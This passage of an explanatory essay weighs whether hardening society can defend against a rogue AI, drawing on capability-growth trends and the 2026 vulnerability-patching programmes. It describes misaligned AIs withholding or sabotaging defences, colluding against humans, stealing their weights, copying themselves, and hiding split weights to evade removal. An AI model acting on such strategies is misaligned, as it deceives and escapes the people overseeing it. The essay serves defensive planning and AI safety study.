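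He concedes that many of these defences would take too long to install in today's world. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He doesn't expect humans to win outright, but he thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

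### Whether there would be a second AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and added his own comments. He agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, and admits that a messy war is more realistic than the quick massacre in his scenario. He also agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures fast enough, but he doubts that such a rival would exist.

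Kokotajlo expects power to have concentrated by then. The leading company's AIs would help it buy, absorb or outcompete its rivals, so almost all new technology would come from AIs working towards the same misaligned goals. Even if a friendly AI survived elsewhere, he fears a six-month lead would be too large, because AI would be improving so quickly. The leader might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months.

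The AI researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine, because building physical infrastructure takes years, and so would an AI takeover. Who is right may depend on how the AI attacks. Suppose a rogue AI needed three years to build a robot army. Defenders who were six months behind but noticed at once would match its starting technology with two and a half years left. But the AI that got through AISI's hardened network typically took about 15 hours, which is too short for defenders to close a six-month gap. Davidson's argument works better for robots and factories than for hacking or persuasion, unless the defenders have prepared in advance.

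Preventing a massacre is also easier than winning a war. Kokotajlo points out that France could have a power grid that no superintelligence can hack and still lose to a huge army of robots made in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, answered that Buterin's first precondition is meant to rule this out, because under it no single AI would control all the armed forces. Finnveden doubts that police AIs could hold off a national military, but he thinks a government might buy military AI from several companies. Kokotajlo expects that the government in his scenario wouldn't, because it would already trust the leading company's AIs and dividing up the military would slow it down against China.

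The argument is a reason to avoid relying on a single leading AI. Buterin warns that helping one well-meaning company win the race would remove the rivals who could oppose its AI if that AI turned out to be misaligned. Davidson similarly sees a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into one project. Kokotajlo shares the worry about a single dominant AI, but he would rather have countries regulate AI development together, because he thinks AI generally favours attack over defence.

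### Whether an AI could withhold good defences

If the best AIs are misaligned, people may end up asking the AIs they need protection from to design their defences. The LessWrong commenter abramdemski objects that Buterin's filters, sensors and secure code would all come from AIs in the same coalition. If a defence threatened the coalition's plans, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

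Davidson thinks people might catch an AI that is holding back good ideas for defence. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. He admits that a company probably wouldn't make this much effort, and that it is unclear how much it would help.

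Kokotajlo compares the situation to the public's relationship with OpenAI. Outside experts could list the best ways to prevent a few people at an AI company from gaining too much power, and OpenAI might be doing none of the top ten. The public wouldn't treat this as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what OpenAI should be doing. Similarly, a misaligned AI could appear to work on many defences while neglecting the ones that would stop it. A few employees might become suspicious but fail to convince the rest.

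Finnveden thinks the comparison understates a company's influence over its own AI. A few non-profits putting pressure on OpenAI would achieve little, but the US government and most of civil society together could achieve a lot. A company whose whole staff wanted better defences would be more like the latter. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company that already distrusts its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted theirs. By the end, they disagreed more about whether people would look for sabotage than about whether people could detect it.

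Some of an AI's suggestions are also hard to check. People can test a better air filter with smoke, but testing whether a new vaccine has a hidden weakness could take years. A deceptive AI would find it easier to withhold ideas that no human expert would think of, because experts wouldn't notice they were missing.

### Whether misaligned AIs would work together

Several competing AIs might not help humans if all of them were misaligned. Finnveden expects they would probably be motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Companies train their AIs with similar methods and data, so if one company fails to align its AI, the others are more likely to fail too.

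Davidson asks why AIs would side with one another instead of with humans. If even one faction worked with humans, it could report the others. Humans can talk to AIs about as easily as AIs can talk to each other, and they can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. AIs plotting a takeover would be breaking the law and lying, which gives them reason to distrust each other. An AI that benefits little from more resources might also accept a modest payment to side with humans.

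In the same LessWrong thread, Thane Ruthenis objects that humans couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. It could also tamper with any tool it gave them to check whether it had kept its word. Finnveden favours offering deals, but thinks it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer large shares of all future resources, even if this would prevent a takeover. The AIs wouldn't have to rely on each other's promises, because they could try to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power afterwards. Once AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't tell which one was telling the truth about the others.

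Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, whereas humans might not. But he noted that a few people could make a credible offer without everyone's agreement. He also thought some evidence could be simple enough for humans to judge, such as records of an AI trying to steal its own weights. AIs could avoid plans that leave such evidence, but they would then have fewer options. The prospect of betrayal is therefore an obstacle even if no AI ever betrays the others. This obstacle is more likely to matter while humans can still check an informer's claims and punish the AIs it exposes.

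### When more effort favours defence

If attackers and defenders become more capable at the same time, it isn't obvious which side benefits. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when both invest more. In its simplest model of hacking, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is A × (N − D) / N. For a system with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results.

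| Flaws the defender finds | Left for an equally good attacker | Left for an attacker who can find twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 30 | 21 | 42 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 70 | 21 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more effort helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who has by then found almost all of them. In the right-hand column, a better attacker has a big advantage in the middle rows but almost none near the bottom. If the model is right, the gap between the two AIs matters most when the defender's work is half finished, and a defender who finishes it can keep up even with the weaker AI.

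A defender has to find nearly all of the flaws, though. If a system has 10,000 flaws and the defender finds 99% of them, 100 remain, and an attacker may need only one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended route must be nearly useless to the attacker. With enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every route fully. With less investment, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit. And the attack as a whole must succeed if and only if it succeeds on at least one route.

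Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its missile and the defender fires one at each, then on average two missiles get through when the attacker launches 10, and 200 get through when it launches 1,000. More investment on both sides therefore means more damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might do better, because they can hover around a target and block every approach, but this is far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens for future work, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises the concern that even a very capable AI might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one had designed.

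Software fits the conditions better, but only if defenders fix flaws faster than programmers add new ones. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a related result about repeated testing and repair. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics is more general. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given attack that still works. If every repair works and lasts, about 1,150 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of blocking all of them, or about 115 rounds if the chance of finding each attack is 10%. But if the list of possible attacks grows without limit, the defender can eventually block any particular attack and still always have others open.

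Defending against a takeover seems closer to the case where the list of possible attacks keeps growing, especially if a strongly superhuman AI can use strategies that nobody has imagined. Defenders therefore have the best chance of fixing every weakness in small, stable systems, such as the program that controls a power station's emergency shutdown, rather than in society as a whole.

An attacker and a defender who use similar AIs may also find many of the same flaws. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, this helps the defender, who can fix what the attacker would have found. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cautions that their result assumes companies will invest in defence. A small firm that buys no new tools stays near the top of the table while its attackers get better.

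### What early access achieved in 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defences in time. In the LessWrong thread, before he had read Buterin's essay, he asked where the AI was that talks people out of delusions encouraged by other AIs, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences. His examples show that people often fail to put defences in place when they could, which is a different problem from defensive AI not being good enough.

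AI companies did try to act beforehand in cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Claude Mythos Preview before public release so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and CNA doesn't say how many of the flaws they had fixed.

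More is known about open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. The available counts differ a great deal.

| Count | Flaws | Known to be fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May: serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, November: all flaws disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| VulnCheck, November: all findings that Anthropic lists | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

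The November figure of 12% comes from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The lowest share comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's total is more than seven times the number Anthropic says it has disclosed, so 12% is probably the fairer measure of how maintainers are coping. The difference between 217 and 629 fixes is harder to explain. Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic had released too little detail for others to check its claims.

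Even on the higher figures, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a patch, test it and persuade users to install it. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Some reports were also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck.

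In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders fix every flaw they find. If they found all 100 flaws in a system but fixed only 12, an attacker who also found them all would have 88 to use instead of none. A rogue AI running inside the developer might be able to read the list of unfixed flaws instead of searching for them.

Companies that can repair their own software without waiting for a volunteer seem to do better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

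OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has concentrated on fixing flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June people had marked over 70,000 of its security tool's findings as fixed, and software had automatically counted more than 500,000 others as fixed. OpenAI sells the tool and doesn't give the total number of findings, so the share still open is unknown. It also pays security researchers to check reports and patches before they reach open-source maintainers. In its first five days, this effort found hundreds of possible problems and got dozens of patches accepted. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic likewise promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

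Many defenders also get AI that is more restricted than a rogue AI, which would have no reason to refuse its own requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in tests, OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the version available through the Daybreak Blue tier answered 2%. Some of these requests involved building attacks, so there are good reasons for the limits. But Hugging Face's investigators had already found in July that such limits can hinder defenders during an attack.

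### The lag of open-weight models

Defenders who can't get early access can use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did. If these still trail the best closed models by four to eight months, as AISI estimated in 2025, and the lag applies to hacking, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between August and December 2026. Anyone could then remove its safeguards and use it to look for the flaws that Glasswing had found. In early November, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed were still unpatched. A head start of this length gives defenders time to find a great many flaws, but at the 2026 pace volunteers don't have time to fix them.

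The lag helps defenders only if the rogue AI runs on an open model. It hurts them if the rogue AI is a leading company's most advanced model. The company's staff might have nothing better to use against it than a copy of the same model, which could be misaligned in the same way. Outsiders relying on open models would be four to eight months behind. Kokotajlo thinks a gap of about that size would be too large, while Davidson thinks it would be bearable.

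Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else comes close to keeping up, so he considers it risky to oppose open-weight models on principle. Kokotajlo agrees that opposing open models becomes riskier, despite their other disagreements. But publishing a model's weights also gives them to attackers, who can often adopt a new tool faster than defenders can. Buterin also doesn't think that releasing a model openly is a good enough reason to speed up the development of the most advanced AI.

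## Where the window lies and how long it lasts

To decide what to build, defenders need to know at what capability level the middle window opens and how quickly AI developers will pass through it. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows why the window might exist.

Suppose a rogue AI's odds of succeeding in a takeover attempt rise with its capability, and hardening always divides those odds by ten. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance, and odds of 10 to 1 mean a chance of about 91%.

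| Odds of takeover without hardening | Chance without hardening | Chance with hardening | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.009 |
| 1 to 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 9% | 41 |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 50% | 41 |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 91% | 8 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.09 |

Hardening that cuts a rogue AI's odds of success tenfold helps most when it turns odds of roughly 3 to 1 in the AI's favour into 3 to 1 against it, which lowers the AI's chance of success by about 52 percentage points. It helps little against the weakest AI, which poses hardly any risk to begin with, or against the strongest, which still has odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour after the cut.

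The hump appears even though none of these AIs finds a way round the defences. Hardening cuts the odds tenfold for each of them, and the benefit shrinks at both ends of the curve only because a probability can't go below zero or above 100%. So the shape of the curve is not evidence that a superintelligence would defeat hardening.

This model's result depends mostly on the assumption that hardening has a constant tenfold effect, which both sides of the dispute reject. Yudkowsky and Soares expect hardening to become less effective as AI improves. If it divided odds of 100 to 1 by only 1.1, it would remove 0.1 percentage points, instead of the 8 removed by a tenfold effect. People who trust physical and mathematical limits expect the opposite. If a barrier based on those limits turned odds of 10,000 to 1 into even odds, it would remove 50 points, and the curve would not fall at all.

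### Why the edges are blurred

Even a benefit of 0.009 percentage points can matter, because there may be many weak AIs. If a thousand of them each made one independent attempt at odds of 1 to 10,000, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9.5%. Hardening would lower this to 1%. Near the upper edge, repeated attempts make hardening less useful. At odds of 10 to 1, it lowers the chance of success by 41 points for a single attempt but by only 12 for a series of three. If rogue AIs can keep trying, the window therefore moves towards weaker systems.

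The window has no lower edge if damage short of takeover counts. An AI with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over the world might have an even chance of shutting down a hospital's computers, and the same tenfold cut in its odds would lower that chance by 41 percentage points. Hardening helps most at a different level of capability for each kind of harm, and that level is lower for lesser harms. The claim that hardening matters only against moderately capable AI therefore applies only to takeover.

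Uncertainty about an AI's capability also widens the range in which hardening is worthwhile, because a planner can ignore the possibility of a weaker AI only if very sure that the AI will be overwhelmingly strong. Suppose a planner's best guess is that a future AI would have 10,000 to 1 odds of success, but the planner sees a 20% chance that the true odds are even. Hardening lowers the AI's chance of success by only 0.09 percentage points if the best guess is right, but by about 8 points when averaged over both possibilities.

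### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

Carlsmith asks what AI could do for people while it is in the same range of capability. In his "AI for AI safety sweet spot", AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to do the work, but have no non-trivial chance of disempowering humanity, given people's countermeasures. Hardening is one of those countermeasures, so it enlarges the sweet spot. AIs in the sweet spot can then do more hardening, which enlarges it further.

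The sweet spot and the middle window overlap only partly. If "non-trivial" means more than 1%, the sweet spot in the odds model ends at pre-hardening odds of AI success of about 1 to 100 if society doesn't harden and about 1 to 10 if it does. But in this model hardening removes the most risk beyond the sweet spot, at pre-hardening odds of about 3 to 1, where it still leaves the AI a 24% chance of success.

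Carlsmith calls the region beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. The danger within this zone grows when AIs have more paths to power and easier ones, and when fewer AIs would have to cooperate to take it. Closing some paths could therefore help even beyond the sweet spot, provided the AIs' motives are already fairly good.

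He has three main worries about the sweet spot:

- It may not exist, because AIs able to improve safety radically could already take over.
- It may be so narrow that AI developers pass through it before anyone can use it.
- People may be unable to get useful safety work out of the AIs, for example because they can't judge its quality or because the AIs sabotage it.

In cybersecurity, events in 2026 give some reason to doubt the first worry. Claude Mythos Preview helped defenders find thousands of serious software flaws, and nobody has shown that it could take over the world. But finding flaws falls far short of the radical improvement Carlsmith has in mind, since most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic disclosed remained unpatched.

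The third also has some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing such tests is part of safety work, while AI is already speeding up the development of more capable AI. Together, these match another of Carlsmith's concerns, that the abilities needed for safety may arrive later than those needed to automate AI research. METR's result doesn't show sabotage, because the models may just have been bad at the task.

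If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing it inside the sweet spot, because the AIs would be less helpful earlier and more dangerous later. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since an early slowdown might make later ones easier by giving people practice and building the necessary institutions. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who promises to slow down at the last moment.

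In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, John Wentworth accepts the single line of capability as a simplification for a toy model. He objects more strongly to a second line in Carlsmith's framework, which marks the most capable AI that a developer can safely use. He points out that safety depends on much more than capability, and that each developer has its own line, while humanity's survival depends on all of them. He also complains that the essay classifies the worries people express rather than the ways future AIs might fail. Carlsmith replies that he left out many of these complications to keep the framework simple.

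Wentworth's points also apply to hardening. Because an AI's abilities are uneven, each attack route has its own window, and one may close before another opens. The most careful company also can't keep the window open alone if a less careful one trains a system too capable for hardening to matter.

### How fast capability is growing

METR measures AI capability by the length of tasks. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the AI would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

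Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that her METR colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

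In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which draws on reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January figures, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

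AISI makes similar measurements for hacking, but at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend.

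AISI's figures have their own weaknesses. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on little more than a third of the set, relying on experts' estimates for the rest. It also limits how much text a model can process per task. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, so the published horizons understate what these models can do. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out.

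The doubling time makes a great difference to a slow defence. The table shows how much task length would grow during 24 months of installation.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's November 2025 estimate for hacking | 8-fold |
| 7 months | METR's older estimate for software | 11-fold |
| 4.7 months | AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking | 34-fold |
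| 4 months | Round figure for recent trends | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | About 100-fold |

If the length of task that AIs can do doubles every four months, it doubles six times in 24 months. AIs that could do a week's work when engineers began the installation could then do 64 weeks' work by the time it was finished. The engineers therefore have to design for attackers more capable than any that exist when they start. None of these trends is guaranteed to continue, and AISI presents its own as a description of past results, not a prediction.

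### How long defences take to install

For some sectors, 24 months is optimistic. In January 2023 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered new standards for detecting intruders inside the networks that run the power grid. It approved the standards in June 2025 and gave some operators about five more years to comply. At four months per doubling, more than 20 doublings would fit between the order and the last deadline, far too many to extrapolate the trend sensibly.

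Hospitals can be slow to fix a security flaw even when the fix is free. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later. The worm still disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Old equipment is harder to fix than an unpatched computer, because a hospital may keep a scanner for ten years or more and depend on its manufacturer for updates.

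DNA synthesis screening shows how long a measure can remain optional. The US government published guidance on screening orders in 2010, after some large manufacturers had already agreed to screen. The guidance was still voluntary when the government revised it in 2023. An attacker needs only one manufacturer that doesn't screen, so protection depends more on the last company to start screening than on the average one.

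The technology already existed in all three cases. Much of the delay came from writing rules, finding money and working around services that people couldn't switch off. Governments could shorten that delay if they were alarmed enough. Manufacturing is harder to speed up. Utilities have recently had to wait two years or more for large power transformers, so they can't get spares in an emergency.

### Why task length is a poor guide to takeover

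A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't make a takeover 64 times more likely. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR's tasks differ from real work in several ways, which METR's researchers acknowledge. A computer can score the tasks, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. These conditions make the tasks easier than a takeover attempt would usually be.

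AIs also do much worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours or a little less, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. At four months per doubling, that gap is about 15 months of progress. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

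In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AIs can do, and that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. But OpenAI's own figures also show that its horizon at a lower success rate more than doubled in the seven months from March to October. Its agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long.

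If AI systems' real ability trails METR's results by a constant factor, the window opens later but lasts just as long. If their real ability also grows more slowly than those results, the window lasts longer too.

Measuring an AI by task length can also make it look less dangerous than it is. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour work, since people could share them out. If part of a takeover plan can be divided in the same way, many copies of an AI with a short horizon could carry out that part together. An AI that can retry unnoticed may also need much less than 50% reliability. AISI's hacking tasks are a better guide than most software work, but they cover only one attack route.

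### How many months the window might last

With one more assumption, the odds model can turn these growth rates into a length of time. If the window is the range in which hardening removes at least ten percentage points of risk, it runs from odds of about 1 to 8 up to about 79 to 1, a rise of roughly 620-fold. How quickly an AI crosses it depends on how much its odds rise each time task length doubles, which nobody has measured.

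| Rise in odds per doubling of task length | Window if task length doubles every 4 months | Window if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 37 months | 19 months |
| Tenfold | 11 months | 6 months |

A defence that takes 24 months to prepare, started when the window opens, would be ready before the window closes in only one of the four cases, the 37-month one, where it would have 13 months of use. Real odds might not rise this smoothly. They could stay low for years and then jump when AIs acquire some missing ability, such as running robots without human help.

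The two-month column allows for the possibility that AI may speed up its own development. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about that.

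The two-month column is best read as a warning about what would happen if the acceleration continued. It doesn't show that task length now doubles every two months. The index is a different measure, METR's figure of 3.6 months may already include some of the speed-up, and the earlier growth that METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

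Some well-known researchers now think there is very little time left. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. Mother Jones describes the expectation of an overthrow within months as an outlying view, and reports that even among people who fear AI takeover, most think such extreme risks are a few years away.

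In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. For hardening, this favours starting with measures that take days or weeks, such as applying patches, replacing leaked passwords and having staff on call at weekends. A project that takes years is more worthwhile if its protection doesn't depend on how capable the attacker is. For instance, a control system with no outside connection loses less of its value during six doublings than a filter trained to recognise the attacks of 2026.

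If developers chose to slow down, the window would last longer but stay at the same level of capability. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, each window in the four-month column would last twice as long. The 11-month window would last about 22 months, still slightly too short for a 24-month project that began on its first day.

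## What delaying an early rogue AI achieves

Quick measures such as patches may slow a determined rogue AI, though few people expect them to stop it for good. If the AI is spreading, the delay gives people a chance to remove its copies faster than it makes new ones. Other kinds of resilience also affect timing. Stores of food and medicine may make leaders more willing to switch off the systems a rogue AI runs on, and an AI that hasn't yet gone rogue may put off its attempt if it expects to fail.

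### Copying against removal

Suppose an escaped AI's copies double every 10 days if nobody interferes. Defenders find and wipe copies at a rate that would halve their number every 20 days if the AI stopped copying itself. Together, these rates make the number of copies double every 20 days. If defenders worked fast enough that their removals alone would halve the number every 8 days, it would instead halve every 40 days. The table shows what happens to 1,000 copies at several rates of removal.

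| Defenders remove half every | Number of copies | Starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (No removal) | Doubles every 10 days | A million after 100 days |
| 20 days | Doubles every 20 days | A million after 200 days |
| 12 days | Doubles every 60 days | A million after 600 days |
| 10 days | Stays the same | Still 1,000 |
| 8 days | Halves every 40 days | One left after 400 days |
| 5 days | Halves every 10 days | One left after 100 days |

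Defenders who remove copies of a rogue AI more slowly than it makes them only delay it, although the delay is long when the two rates are close. If they remove copies faster, they eventually defeat that particular AI. A modest difference in effort can decide the outcome. For example, defenders who remove half the copies every 12 days eventually lose, while those who do so every 8 days eventually win.

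Hardening can also help defenders by slowing the AI's copying. Defenders who remove half the copies every 20 days can't keep up with an AI that doubles every 10 days. But if patched servers and identity checks lengthen the doubling time to 25 days, the same rate of removal halves the number of copies every 100 days. These barriers need only make copying slower than removal; they don't have to stop the AI permanently.

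Defenders do best if they start early. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a capable AI has become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify. In Gruetzemacher's example, every 10 days that defenders lose in this phase doubles the number of copies they have to find. If they miss the window, they may face a "swarm" of modestly capable agents spread across cloud servers and household devices. These agents are individually unsophisticated but very hard to remove as a group.

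The model favors defenders because it treats every copy as equally easy to find. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 copies are on devices that nobody checks. If defenders remove half the other copies every 8 days, about 175 of those will remain after 100 days, but the 10 hidden copies will have become about 10,000. However, the AI's copying may slow down once it has used up the easiest machines, especially if it needs powerful processors.

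An AI could also prepare for removal. In an example from Gruetzemacher, it splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the program finds that people are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the AI, which now knows why its first attempt failed. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and writes that lifting containment without neutralising the AI "resets the clock".

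### Last-resort options

Some measures would act on every copy of a rogue AI at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI had spread worldwide or was about to, could survive without human maintenance, and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe.

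The first is specialised AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete it. In the model, vermin would slow copying and a hunter would speed up removal. A hunter could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computers where it could, and this advantage might outweigh the hunter's disadvantages. But Vermeer suspects that the limits needed to keep a hunter under human control might make it too weak to win. Nobody has built either tool for this purpose. He still considers them more likely to work than the other two options.

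Shutting down the internet would slow a rogue AI's copying of itself and stop the copies from coordinating. One method is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Stored address records would keep most websites reachable for about a day. Even after that, a capable AI might not be affected, because it could use the numerical addresses directly.

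Another method is for the largest network companies to stop announcing the routes that data should take. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and the AI might find other routes. Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough but much slower, since there are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Doing this would also disrupt banks, power companies and emergency services, and people would have to find the remaining copies of the AI without the internet.

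The most extreme option is to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the pulse's strength to a tenth. Vermeer thinks data centres might survive while the power grid failed, so the attack could harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

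Even a successful pulse might not delay the AI for long. If it destroyed 90% of the copies and the rest kept doubling every 10 days, the AI would have as many copies as before in 33 days. If it destroyed 99%, recovery would take 66 days. A single attack is valuable mainly if people can use the following weeks to remove the remaining copies.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together beforehand and try above all to prevent such a crisis. His conclusion doesn't apply to an AI still confined to known data centres, because people could cut the power, and he deliberately left such local measures out of his study. If defenders can't stop an AI once it has spread, they have more reason to slow it down early, while switching off a few buildings might still be enough.

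### Making a shutdown bearable

Leaders may hesitate to order a large shutdown even if it would work. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI needs to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Switching off one data centre does little harm to the public, but switching off power and production could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care, so he would do that only if humans were about to lose control.

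He therefore wants governments to prepare for the harm their own emergency measures would do. Stores of food and medicine, along with backup power, would make a shutdown less deadly and leaders more willing to order one.

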